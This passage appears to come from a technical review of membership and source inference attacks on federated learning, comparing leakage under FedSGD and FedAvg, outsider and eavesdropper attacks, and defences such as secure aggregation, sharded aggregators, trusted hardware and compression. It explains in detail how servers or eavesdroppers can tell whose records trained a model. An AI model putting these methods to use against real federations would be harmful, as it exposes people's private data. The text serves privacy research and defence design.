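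| Data | $\alpha$ | FedSGD | FedAvg, 1 local epoch | FedAvg, 5 local epochs | FedAvg, 10 local epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1 | 28.5% | 26.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Purchases | 1 | 30.6% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| MNIST digits | 1 | 23.1% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 30.9% | 28.5% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 0.1 | 58.3% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| Purchases | 0.1 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
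| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 50.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 42.3% |
| Synthetic | 0.1 | 55.9% | 53.6% | 50.8% | 51.7% |

The attack's success rate rose in every setting as the clients' data became less alike, and the choice of algorithm mattered less. When the photos were split most unevenly, the gap between FedSGD and FedAvg with ten local epochs was about four percentage points, compared with 33 when the clients' data were alike. In several rows the order reversed. When the digits were split most unevenly, the success rate against FedAvg with ten local epochs was eight points lower than against FedSGD, and 16 points lower than against FedAvg with one local epoch. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer training also helped each client's model handle the other clients' digits, which made the models' losses harder to tell apart.

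A server could get most of the large numbers at $\alpha = 0.1$ from labels. If a client has nearly all the deer photos, a deer photo probably came from that client. If the distribution divides each class among the ten clients, the client with the most records of a class holds, on average, about 12% of them at $\alpha = 100$, 29% at $\alpha = 1$ and 67% at $\alpha = 0.1$. A server that knew these shares and always named the largest holder would be right about that often, without testing the record. At $\alpha = 0.1$, none of the 16 results clearly beats this baseline. At $\alpha = 1$, only the results for photos with five or ten local epochs beat it by a wide margin.

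Another experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this reading. When they added enough noise to ruin the photo models at $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on new photos fell to 13.7% under FedSGD and 9.9% under FedAvg, compared with 10% for guessing. Source inference still succeeded 22.1% of the time under FedSGD and 19.5% under FedAvg. A model that can't classify photos may still favour the classes its client has most of, and this is enough to reveal the source of many records. The results for clients with similar data are therefore better evidence about individual records.

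### How closely the models fitted their data

Over 20 rounds, a FedAvg client with ten local epochs made 200 passes over its data, while a FedSGD client made 20. The models were therefore very different by the end, and Hu and colleagues report how much they differed for $\alpha = 1$ and ten local epochs.

| Data | FedSGD accuracy: training / new data | FedAvg accuracy: training / new data | Source inference: FedSGD / FedAvg |
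|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 67.8% / 64.5% | 96.3% / 70.1% | 28.5% / 55.8% |
| Purchases | 87.8% / 85.9% | 94.2% / 89.5% | 30.6% / 34.8% |
| MNIST digits | 99.3% / 99.1% | 99.7% / 99.2% | 23.1% / 22.1% |
| Synthetic | 84.3% / 83.9% | 94.2% / 93.8% | 30.9% / 28.5% |

On the photos, the FedAvg model did 26 points better on its training data than on new data, compared with three points for the FedSGD model. The attack succeeded about twice as often against the FedAvg model. These results don't show that sharing weights reveals more than sharing gradients, because a FedSGD model trained until it overfitted as badly might have leaked far more than this one did.

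On the synthetic data, too, the FedAvg model fitted its training data ten points better than the FedSGD model, but it did as well on new data as on its training data, and source inference didn't improve. On the purchase data, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data grew from two points to five, and leakage rose slightly. Leakage seems to depend on this gap, which more local training widened on some datasets and not on others. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the overfitting of the clients' own models. But they found that extra local epochs strongly increased overfitting only for the photos, so the near doubling of leakage on evenly divided purchases still lacks a full explanation.

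The comparison also used the same attack for both algorithms, and that attack suits weights, because the loss of a one-step model is a weak signal. Hu and colleagues justify using the loss with a formula for the probability that client $k$ holds record $z$. Averaged over what the server doesn't know about the other records, it is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{without}}(z) - \ell_k(z)}{\gamma} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right),$$

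where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\ell_k(z)$ is the loss of the client's model, $\ell_{\text{without}}(z)$ is the typical loss of models that never trained on the record, $\gamma$ describes how random the training is, and $\lambda$ is the prior probability, here 1 in 10. If the client's loss is typical, the probability stays at 10%. It reaches 50% when the loss is lower than typical by $2.2\gamma$.

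The derivation uses Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption about where training ends up. A model one step away from the global weights clearly doesn't satisfy it, so the formula doesn't justify treating the loss as the best score for a FedSGD server. Using the projection test on linear layers or comparing gradient directions might have revealed much more from the same gradients.

### From source inference to membership

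The formula above gives the probability that a record is in one client's dataset, which is close to a membership test. But source inference starts with a record known to be in the training data, so the server only has to find the client whose model has the lowest loss on it. A membership attacker has to decide whether the lowest loss is low enough to indicate that the record was used in training, because some client's model will have the lowest loss even on a record that no client trained on.

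Membership inference can succeed where source inference fails, and vice versa. If the global model has memorised a record over many rounds, every client starts from weights that already fit it. All ten clients' models then have a low loss on the record, which exposes it as a member but makes its source hard to find. If one hospital sees nearly all the patients with a rare disease, the server can guess the source of such a record from its label, but the label doesn't reveal whether the patient was in the training data. A ranking of FedSGD and FedAvg by source inference may therefore not hold for membership inference.

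Few studies directly compare membership inference under FedSGD and FedAvg. *FedMIA* did not test FedSGD, and the projection test on language models used only gradients. Chang and colleagues come closest, but their FedSGD test left out the clients' gradients and used a much less accurate model than their FedAvg tests on the same photos. None of these studies gives a server both gradients and weights from the same clients and uses the strongest attack it can on each.

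### What a fair test would look like

An experiment could compare FedSGD with FedAvg using a single training run. Clients train with FedAvg. In every round, each client also computes the gradient on all its records at the global weights it received, and the experimenter saves this gradient without using it for training. Each client therefore produces two messages per round, a gradient and a set of updated weights, from the same records and starting weights. One attacker gets the gradients and another gets the updated weights. Because the training was identical, any difference in their success comes from the messages and the attacks.

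Deciding which algorithm an operator should use requires two separate runs, because a real FedSGD federation goes through different model weights during training and sends many more updates. The runs can't match in every respect. In the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues, FedSGD clients made more passes over their data than FedAvg clients to reach the same accuracy. Stopping both runs at equal accuracy means accepting unequal training, while stopping them after equal passes may leave models with different accuracy. Both comparisons are worth making, because the one at equal accuracy answers the operator's question and the one at equal passes helps to show whether extra training explains the result.

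The attacker should get every update from the run under both FedSGD and FedAvg, and the experimenter should tune each algorithm's learning rate separately. The report should include accuracy on training data and on new data, so that readers can see whether one model simply overfitted more. At least one run should stop when accuracy on new data levels off, because a careful operator would stop there.

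The result can depend on the choice of attack. In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues write that attacks which follow loss or confidence over rounds perform better than attacks on the updates. The results in *FedMIA* are more mixed. On skin photos with AlexNet, following the loss over rounds had a higher AUC than the cosine version of *FedMIA*, 0.94 against 0.87, but found far fewer members at an FPR of 0.1%. In the same experiments, the length of the candidate's gradient performed close to chance, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on the classification tasks, so an experimenter who attacked the weights only with gradient length would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

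Each type of message, gradients or weights, should therefore be tested with a set of attacks that includes those designed for the other type. A server that receives gradients can take a step and measure the loss. A server that receives weights can compute a pseudo-gradient and compare directions, or test whether the candidate's inputs lie in the span of a layer's change. The experimenter also needs to choose which rounds each attack uses, because later updates can add noise. The cosine version of *FedMIA*, for example, weakened slightly after about 200 rounds. The experimenter should pick the best attack for each type of message on some training runs and report its score on others, so that the reported score isn't inflated by chance.

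The non-members should come from the same population and the same classes as the target client's records, and no client should have trained on them. Otherwise the server can score well by recognising another client's data or telling classes apart. The cleanest way is to split the available records at random before each run and train on half of them. Over several runs, each record is then a member in some runs and a non-member in others, so an unusually easy record can't consistently favour one group.

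The main score should be the TPR at a low FPR, which takes more records to measure than many federated studies have used. With 100 non-members, the smallest nonzero FPR an experiment can measure is 1%. With 10,000, an FPR of 0.1% allows ten false positives, enough to set a rough threshold. The number of members also matters. If an attack identifies 20% of 1,000 members from one message and 25% from the other, the five-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the records are independent. Records used to train the same model are not quite independent, and repeated runs would show how much the result varies.

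The test should also cover several datasets and a range of local epochs, because a result from one dataset may not hold for another. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, FedAvg with ten local epochs leaked three times as much as FedSGD on evenly divided photos. The choice made little difference on the synthetic data, and FedAvg leaked less on the most unevenly divided digits.

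## What attackers outside the training can learn

Most people who might want to know whether a federation trained on someone's record are outsiders, meaning they neither run its server nor take part as clients. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders as generally less dangerous than insiders. This is true of an outsider who can only query the finished model, but an eavesdropper who reads all the traffic on unencrypted connections sees every message the server sends or receives.

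### Attacks on finished tabular models

Pêra and colleagues attacked finished models trained on tabular data (records in rows and columns), the form in which hospitals and banks keep much of their personal data. Their nine datasets range from 318 patients in a gallstone study to 48,446 shoppers. They set aside half of each dataset for the attacker, trained the model on three quarters of the rest and took the non-members from the remaining quarter. In the federated experiments, three clients held equal shares of the training records and together trained a neural network, a logistic regression (a linear classifier) or an XGBoost model. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It has no fixed list of weights for a server to average, so its federated version is neither FedSGD nor FedAvg.

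The attacker knew the type of model and could query the final version, but could not observe the training. Pêra and colleagues tried three families of attack. In a shadow-model attack, the attacker uses its own model to learn how outputs differ between members and non-members.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, uses up to 256 reference models, about half of them trained on the candidate record. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the confidence of the models trained on the candidate and another to the confidence of the rest, then checks which distribution better fits the target model's confidence. RMIA also uses reference models, to estimate a model's normal confidence on the candidate. The attacker then checks whether the target model's confidence exceeds the normal level by more on the candidate than on other records from the population.

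Most attacks on the federated models scored close to guessing, though a few configurations did better. Pêra and colleagues report these results as AUCs, without a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so an attack could still have identified a handful of people with certainty. Some test sets are also tiny. The gallstone data leave only 40 non-members. With 40 members and 40 non-members, random guessing gives an AUC below 0.43 or above 0.57 more than a quarter of the time.

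The federated models also fitted their training data less closely than models trained centrally on the same records. The table averages the accuracies that Pêra and colleagues report for the nine datasets.

| Model | Central training: training data / new data | Federated training: training data / new data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.8% / 72.5% | 76.8% / 71.1% |
| Logistic regression | 83.5% / 72.0% | 77.6% / 70.7% |
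| XGBoost | 98.9% / 72.1% | 61.6% / 54.5% |

The looser fit only slightly reduced the accuracy of the neural network and the logistic regression on new data. XGBoost learned much less, so it had little to leak. On a dataset that sorts people into 30 types by the places they visit, its accuracy on new people fell from 59% to 20%.

Some models fitted their training data very closely, which the averages don't show. On the same location data, the federated neural network classified 96% of its training records correctly but only 61% of new ones. An attacker could call a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. This crude rule would be right about 68% of the time on the neural network and 69% on the federated logistic regression. It would also mislabel about 60% of non-members as members, so it couldn't establish that any one person was in the data. Pêra and colleagues tried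 this rule only on centrally trained models.

One of their central results suggests that the stronger attacks sometimes failed even when a model leaked membership. A random forest, another model built from decision trees, did over 40 percentage points better on its training data than on new location data, yet LiRA's AUC was only 0.507. The crude rule would have had an AUC of about 0.73 on the same forest. The low LiRA score is therefore better evidence of a weak attack than of a safe model, and the near-chance results on federated models may have the same cause. Pêra and colleagues warn that weak attacks can create a false sense of privacy.

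### Unique records

Pêra and colleagues also report that records with a unique combination of traits, such as age, gender, state and country, are highly exposed. On a lifestyle dataset, RMIA correctly labelled nearly all of the 1,856 unique records as members. On data from COVID-19 patients, the shadow-model attack that used only predicted labels identified 99.7% of 330 unique records as members.

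These figures come from XGBoost models trained centrally, without defences. On the lifestyle data, the central model classified all its training records correctly and the federated one only 42%, so the finding may not carry over to federated training. The test also covered only unique records that were members. Without a false-positive rate for unique non-members, it is unclear how much of the success came from attacks that label almost every unusual record a member. One attack that identified 100% of the unique lifestyle records had an average AUC of just 0.52 on that dataset across six types of model.

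### Outsiders and insiders in an early federation

*Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gave an early account of outsider and insider attacks. In the paper's federation, each party trains its own model on its own records and sends no gradients or weights. When a user submits a query, every party's model makes a prediction, and the user receives the average.

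An outsider sees only the average of the parties' predictions, so even if the outsider establishes that a record was in the training data, any one party can plausibly deny having held it. In source inference, an insider who sees each party's prediction tries to work out which party holds a known training record. With three parties, one of them the attacker, guessing would be right half the time, but the insider was right 69.3% of the time on census records and 82.1% on small photographs.

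Truex and colleagues compare these figures with outsider accuracies of 59.9% on the census records and 90.4% on the photographs. The two attackers are trying to learn different things, so the comparison can't show which is stronger. The outsider figures are also the same as the paper's results for single decision trees outside any federation, and they don't measure how much the averaging protects anyone.

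Truex and colleagues also point out that parties gain most from a federation when their data differ, because their models then make different mistakes. But those differences make it easier for an insider to tell whose data a record came from.

### Finished image models

Outsiders have had more success against image models. In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 that ten clients had trained with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 photos. The attacker could only submit images and read the predicted probabilities. An ordinary loss attack had an AUC of 0.75 on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The model classified about 85% of new photos correctly.

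Their own attack had an AUC of 0.88. It blurs a photo in five steps, from 32 by 32 pixels down to a single block of colour, and measures how fast the model loses confidence in its original answer. The idea is that a model relies on fine detail to recognise photos it has memorised. Write $x_0$ for the original photo, $x_5$ for the last blurred version and $f(x)$ for the model's confidence in its original answer. The score is the average drop per step,

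$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(f(x_{k-1}) - f(x_k)\big) = \frac{f(x_0) - f(x_5)}{5}.$$

The intermediate steps cancel out, leaving the confidence on the original photo minus the confidence on a plain coloured square. The plain square should reveal very little about whether the photo was in the training data, so the score should perform much like the original confidence alone. The rise from 0.75 to 0.88 is therefore hard to explain, and the experiment covers only one model and one dataset. The 0.75 is safer to rely on and is already well above guessing.

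Attacks that work on photos don't work on every image task either. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested an external attacker on handwritten digits. Eight clients trained with FedAvg for 15 rounds of one local epoch each. The attack's advantage, the largest gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold, was close to zero, at 0.005 when the clients' data were alike and 0.015 when they differed. When the data were alike, the model was 98.6% accurate on new digits, which leaves little room for its behavior on training digits to differ.

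### How the choice of protocol reaches the finished model

Someone who only queries the finished model sees no gradients and no client's weights. A low score for this attacker is therefore no evidence about which of the two leaks more. The reverse inference works a little better. The server also has the finished model, so it can run any attack that a user can. For one training run, with $M$ again standing for whether the candidate was in the data,

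$$I(M; \text{answers}) \le I(M; \text{final weights}) \le I(M; \text{everything the server sees}).$$

An outsider's success thus sets a minimum for what the server could achieve, but an outsider's failure sets no maximum.

FedSGD and FedAvg can still produce different finished models, and how closely each model fits its training data is the difference that matters to this outsider. In the photo experiment by Hu and colleagues, ten local epochs left the FedAvg model much more overfitted than the FedSGD model. The crude rule of calling a record a member if the model classifies it correctly would be right 63% of the time on the FedAvg model and 52% on the FedSGD model.

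That gap reflects the extra training, not the form of the messages, and an operator could shrink it by ending training earlier.

### An eavesdropper on one side of the traffic

In *Who Owns This Sample*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied federations that train graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Contrary to the usual advice, they argue that clients should upload gradients because weights are riskier if an eavesdropper intercepts them. Anyone who intercepts a client's weights has a working model and can run candidate records through it, which is not possible with a gradient alone.

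The argument is sound for an eavesdropper who reads only uploads, but its importance depends on the amount of local training. Take the earlier one-weight model, which predicts $wx$. The client certainly holds the record $(1, 2)$ and may also hold $(2, 2)$. Suppose the client takes one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, and the eavesdropper doesn't know the starting weight.

An intercepted gradient of $-2$ could mean that the client started at 0 with only the first record, or at 0.4 with both. An intercepted weight of 0.2 could likewise mean that the client started at 0 with one record, or at about $-0.13$ with both. After a single step, the weight still depends mostly on where it started.

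If the client instead trains until the weight stops changing, the weight ends at 2 with only the first record and at 1.2 with both, wherever it started. The eavesdropper can therefore tell from the final weight alone whether the second record was used. Real clients stop well before that point, but more local training makes an intercepted weight more informative by itself.

An eavesdropper who has a gradient but not its starting weights can also learn more than the argument implies. If the model has a separate embedding layer for its input, the non-zero rows of that layer's gradient show which words are in the batch. If the model's first layer instead takes the records directly as input, and the batch is small enough, the eavesdropper can apply the span test by checking whether the candidate lies in the span of that layer's gradient, which doesn't require running the model.

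What an eavesdropper can learn also depends on whether clients send their full weights or only the changes. Many FedAvg clients upload the difference between their new weights and the global ones. An eavesdropper who intercepts only this difference has no working model either.

An eavesdropper who reads every client's uploads can work out the global model without reading the downloads. If clients upload weights, the eavesdropper can average them to get the next global model. If they upload gradients, the eavesdropper also needs one known set of global weights, the dataset sizes and the learning rate. Many federations start from a public pretrained model, which provides the known weights, and the eavesdropper can then repeat each of the server's averaging steps. Missing one gradient prevents the eavesdropper from computing later global models this way, but each intercepted set of weights is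 usable on its own.

An eavesdropper who reads only the downloads sees the global weights under both algorithms. A fellow client sees roughly the same thing, but can also subtract its own update. The eavesdropper cannot see any individual client's contribution. FedSGD usually involves many more downloads, so the eavesdropper can follow the global model in finer steps.

### An eavesdropper on both sides

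Once the eavesdropper also reads the download, the advantage of gradients disappears. The table compares what can be learned from one client's connection.

| Traffic the eavesdropper reads | Client uploads a gradient | Client uploads new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Upload only | No working model, but possibly words or first-layer inputs | A working model for testing any record |
| Download only | Successive global models | Successive global models |
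| Both | The gradient, the weights it belongs to, and the client's model after one step | The client's model and its change during the round |

With both messages, the eavesdropper can compute the candidate's gradient at the correct weights and run the cosine or projection attacks. It can also take the gradient step itself to get a model to test. After one plain step, uploaded gradients and uploaded weights are interchangeable. After several steps, the eavesdropper faces the same comparison between them as the server. The attack on chip-inspection companies also needed both messages, because it subtracted the client's weights from the global weights.

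The attacker that Li and colleagues describe is one of the clients, so it receives the global model every round, and it also intercepts the other clients' gradients. Their reason for uploading gradients instead of weights therefore doesn't hold against this attacker. They claim that gradients are safer, but they didn't test what happens if clients upload weights.

In the paper's experiments, an attacker outside the training inferred membership using the global model and a similar public dataset, without the intercepted gradients. On three citation networks divided among five clients, the attack had AUCs of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.72. These figures are optimistic because the paper reports results for the public dataset that worked best on each target.

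An attacker can use intercepted gradients for source inference, which means working out which client holds a candidate record. The attacker reconstructs each client's part of the network from the gradients and picks the client whose reconstruction is closest to the candidate. With ten clients, this identified the right client 22.9% of the time on one citation network, compared with 10% for guessing. Labels alone may explain some of that success, since the clients held different mixes of classes.

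### A test with full access to the traffic

Lu, Liu and colleagues (*Sharing Models or Coresets*, 2020) simulated an eavesdropper who reads all traffic in both directions. Two clients trained a model together and, as the paper describes it, sent their weights after every local gradient step. The eavesdropper already knew some of the training records and used them to train an attack model like that of Nasr and colleagues. The table shows how often the attack correctly judged whether other records had been used in training. Guessing would score 50%.

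| Data | Training epochs | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 33 | 65.9% | 57.4% |
| Locations | 100 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Purchases | 20 | 75.1% | 55.4% |
| Purchases | 30 | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| Purchases | 100 | 83.4% | 72.0% |

On the location data, the last 67 epochs raised the model's accuracy by about four percentage points and improved the attack by about 16. An operator who could accept the less accurate model could have stopped training earlier and revealed far less about membership. However, the attacker already knew many of the training records, 1,750 of 3,000 in the location data and 6,000 of 30,000 in the purchase data.

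The experiment can't show whether gradients or weights reveal more about membership, because they carry the same information when clients report after every plain gradient step. The attack also didn't depend on intercepting a shared gradient, since the attacker computed its own, as in the attack by Nasr and colleagues. As Lu and colleagues describe the attack, all its measurements could come from the global model, so an eavesdropper who read only the model downloads might have done equally well.

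### What encryption removes

Ordinary transport encryption, such as the TLS protocol that protects web traffic, hides the content of messages in both directions. An eavesdropper without the keys can read neither gradients nor weights, so it no longer matters for this attacker which of the two is shared. The eavesdropper can still see which machines communicate, when, and roughly how much they send.

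An outsider who sees that a clinic takes part in a federation for a rare disease learns something about its patients, though not which of them are in the data. Without compression, a full gradient is the same size as a full set of weights in the same number format, and neither size depends on the records. But if clients save bandwidth by sending only the non-zero rows of an embedding layer, the message size gives a rough count of the different words in the batch.

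Attackers can still use what they receive legitimately when messages are encrypted. In the federation that Li and colleagues studied, encryption would stop the malicious client from intercepting gradients, which would prevent the source-inference attack. The membership attack would still work because it uses the global model that every client receives. Encryption also protects each update only until it reaches the server, which decrypts it.

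## What the server receives: design choices

An operator who wants the server itself to learn less has to change what it receives. Most of the available changes work for both gradients and weights, and some matter more than the choice between the two.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the weighted average of the updates to compute the next global model. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) used this fact to design a protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every weight in the model. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

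Suppose three clients, A, B and C, hold the values 12, 30 and 7 for one weight. Their arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. A and B share the mask 71, A and C share 40, and B and C share 88.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 71 + 40 | 23 |
| B | 30 | − 71 + 88 | 47 |
| C | 7 | − 40 − 88 | 79 |

The three messages add up to 149, which wraps around to 49, the correct sum. The server learns nothing from B's 47 alone, because some choice of masks could have produced it from any true value from 0 to 99. In practice, each pair of clients agrees on one short key, and a pseudorandom generator expands it into one mask for each model weight, so the clients don't have to negotiate millions of masks individually.

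Phones often go offline in the middle of a round. If C disappears before it sends its message, the server has 23 + 47 = 70, which still contains the masks that A and B share with C. Every client therefore splits its key into shares at the start and distributes them among the others. Once enough clients send the server their shares of C's key, the server can rebuild the key, subtract the masks 40 and 88, and get 42, the sum for A and B.

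This repair exposes C if C was only slow, because when its 79 arrives, the server already knows both of C's masks and can compute the 7. To prevent this, each client also adds a personal mask and distributes shares of it, as *Lotto* (2024), a paper on choosing participants securely, explains. The other clients then reveal shares of a client's personal mask if it finished, or shares of its key if it dropped out, but never both.

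The protocol adds little enough traffic to be practical. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 clients, each sending about a million 16-bit values, it uses 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the values without protection.

*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership attack on individual uploads. The attack's precision was up to 70.4% without masks and about 50%, no better than guessing, with them. A test on masked uploads is bound to give a good result, because each one is random by design. The test did not include the sum of the uploads, which the server also gets.

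### What the sum still reveals

With secure aggregation, the server sees roughly what a client sees: the successive global models, but not any other client's individual weights. This makes membership inference somewhat less accurate, as in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, but doesn't prevent it. Chang and colleagues identified half of the CIFAR-100 members at a false-positive rate of 2% using only global models.

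In FedSGD, the sum of the clients' gradients, weighted by dataset size, is the gradient of one large batch containing every client's records. Attacks on shared gradients therefore still apply, but at a larger batch size. In the idealised case of orthogonal gradients, pooling ten equally large clients reduces a member's cosine by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about three. Pooling ten clients with 100 records each would lower the precision of the word-list attack on location profiles from 0.99 to about 0.76. A successful attack on the sum shows only that some client in the group holds the record.

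Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived a limit on how much the sum can reveal. Let $N$ clients each send a gradient computed on $B$ records, and let $d^*$ be the number of independent directions in which these gradients vary. Under assumptions that include identically distributed data, the mutual information between one client's update and the sum in one round is at most

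$$\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the gradients. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so more clients mean less leakage. But the limit is generous. With 100 clients and 10,000 directions, the first term alone allows about 72 bits per round, and whether one record was in the data is a single bit. It would take more than 7,000 clients to bring that term below one bit.

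Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments. With more than 20 clients, it fell below 5% of the information in a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 photos under FedSGD, and below 0.1% of the information in a client's 1,000 photos under FedAvg. These are percentages of different totals. At the paper's estimate of 1,403 bits per photo, they come to at most about 2,200 and 1,400 bits, so the algorithms leaked similar amounts per round.

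Their comparison at equal accuracy is more useful for choosing an algorithm. By the time a linear model trained on handwritten digits reached 85% accuracy, FedSGD had leaked 0.11% of a client's data and FedAvg had leaked 0.058%. FedSGD leaked less in each round but needed more rounds, and the leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds. This favours sending weights, at least under secure aggregation and for this simple model. But extra local epochs raised the leakage per round, though less than proportionally. All these figures are a neural network's estimates of how many bits leaked about a client's data or update, and the network may miss some. None of these experiments tested whether members could be distinguished from non-members.

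Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, did run an attack. They treat the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target's. The server knows that a client sent one of two possible updates, $x$ or $x'$, and has to work out which from the sum. If the others' total behaves like normally distributed noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the difficulty depends on one number,

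$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-x')},$$

the distance between the two updates measured in standard deviations of the noise. Adding clients increases the noise. Adding weights to the model gives the server more places to look for a difference. For the most distinguishable pair of updates of bounded length, $\Delta$ is at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$, with $d$ weights and $n$ other clients. To get it down to one standard deviation for a model with a million weights, the federation would need four million other clients in the round.

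In the experiments, 60 to 90 clients trained a small network for one local epoch. The server estimated the noise by simulating clients on data from the same population. On census records, it could distinguish the two updates with both error rates as low as 0.005. It did even better on handwritten digits, where the model had 7,850 weights instead of 210. Going from 60 to 90 clients hardly helped.

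Despite the title, this experiment differs considerably from the membership game. Ngo and colleagues searched thousands of simulated updates for the easiest pair to distinguish, and the two updates in a pair came from different sets of records. A membership attacker has to detect a difference of one record. Each client in the census experiment had about 300 records, and replacing one of 300 independent records changes their average about 17 times less than replacing all of them. An error rate of 0.005 on both sides corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 5.2, and a $\Delta$ 17 times smaller would give an AUC of only 0.58. This rough figure is for a typical record in one round. An unusual record would be easier to detect, and the server can combine information from multiple rounds.

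### Small groups, conspicuous clients and repeated sums

The masks hide a client's update only among updates the server doesn't know. If seven of ten clients collude with the server, it can subtract their updates from the total, and each remaining update is hidden only among three. Elkordy and colleagues note that many protocols tolerate collusion by up to half of the clients.

A client can also stand out in a large group. FedAvg weights each client by its number of records, so a hospital with 9,000 of the group's 10,000 records supplies nine tenths of the average. Rare data can identify a client too. Bonawitz and colleagues say that with a text model, the server would learn that someone in the group used a word, but not who. If a model instead has an embedding row for each diagnosis code, and only one hospital in the group treats a certain rare disease, the server can easily guess which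 hospital used that disease's code.

The server can separate the clients again by comparing rounds with different participants, because the overlap between the candidate's gradient and a round's sum equals the sum of its overlaps with each client's gradient. Suppose this overlap is 5 when A and B take part, 4 when A and C do, and 1 when B and C do. If each client contributes about the same amount every time, the only solution is 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so A probably holds the record.

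Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, use the same property for a passive attack. They found that separating the clients' contributions to a few such scores gives more accurate membership inference than first trying to separate their whole updates. Real contributions change as the model trains, so the server needs many rounds and a least-squares fit instead of three equations. The participating clients must also vary between rounds. If the same ten hospitals join every round, every sum includes all of them, and the server can't use this method to separate their contributions.

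### Splitting each update among aggregators

An operator can also divide each update so that nobody receives all of it. In *ERIS*, by Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues (2026), some clients act as aggregators, each responsible for a fixed part of the model's weights. Every client splits its update into matching shards and sends each shard to a different aggregator. The aggregators average the shards they receive and return the results, and the clients reassemble the global model. No shard is lost or altered, so the model is the same as it would be with a central server.

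Fenoglio and colleagues tested how accurately one aggregator could infer membership. For comparison, they ran the attack on the final global model alone, without access to the updates. The table shows the percentage of correct membership guesses, averaged over clients with different amounts of data.

| Model and data | Central server | One *ERIS* aggregator | Final global model only |
|---|---|---|---|
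| GPT-Neo, news summaries | 97.9 | 70.6 | 60.5 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 68.2 | 57.4 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 photos | 68.5 | 63.0 | 58.9 |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 65.1 | 56.1 | 55.2 |

The models performed about as well as they did with a central server. But each client had only 4 to 128 records, and the photo model classified just 35% of new photos correctly, so the absolute figures come from a federation with unusually little data.

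The paper proves that an upper limit on leakage falls in inverse proportion to the number of aggregators, but the attack weakened more slowly. Each aggregator for the photo model saw a fiftieth of an update, yet it kept over 40% of the central server's advantage over someone who sees only the final model. The cosine attack suggests why. A member's expected cosine doesn't depend on how many weights the attacker sees, and the random variation around it grows only with the square root of the number of shards. In the earlier example with a million weights and orthogonal gradients, a member of a batch of 10,000 stood out by ten standard deviations. With a fiftieth of the weights, it would still stand out by 1.4 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.84.

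Aggregators are also clients, so they receive the complete global model after every round. An attack that used the models from every round would probably do better than the results in the last column. Aggregators can also collude, and if all of them do, they have every update in full. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest guarding against collusion by using more aggregators, or by running secure aggregation within each shard so that colluding aggregators would see only sums of updates.

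### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX, is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in memory the machine's owner can't read. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program that is running. Clients check the statement and then encrypt their updates so that only this program can decrypt them. The program adds up the updates and releases the sum to the server.

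As Elkordy and colleagues point out, researchers designed such systems to give the same guarantee as cryptographic secure aggregation. The server can still learn everything that sums reveal. But clients must now trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, instead of trusting a minimum number of other clients to keep their secrets.

They also depend on the program not revealing its inputs indirectly. If clients upload only the non-zero rows of an embedding layer, the program accesses the matching memory locations as it adds them. An operator who can observe these accesses learns which words are in the client's data without decrypting anything. A program that goes through the entire table for every client avoids this but needs more computation.

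### Compressed updates

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, for example by sending only the largest entries or a random selection. This can greatly weaken an attack that needs the exact structure of one gradient. When only a tenth of the entries were sent, ProjRes, the projection attack on language models, performed near chance for batches of 16.

Sending sparse updates did not protect against attacks that use a client's updates from many rounds. In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues had two of ten clients send sparse updates while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The stronger version of *FedMIA* had an AUC of 0.82 without the defence and 0.86 with it. The AUC of SeqMIA, which also exploits changes over the rounds, rose from 0.89 to 0.94. The server can add a sparse update to the global weights and get a working model, and the entries kept in the update are usually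 the ones that changed most.

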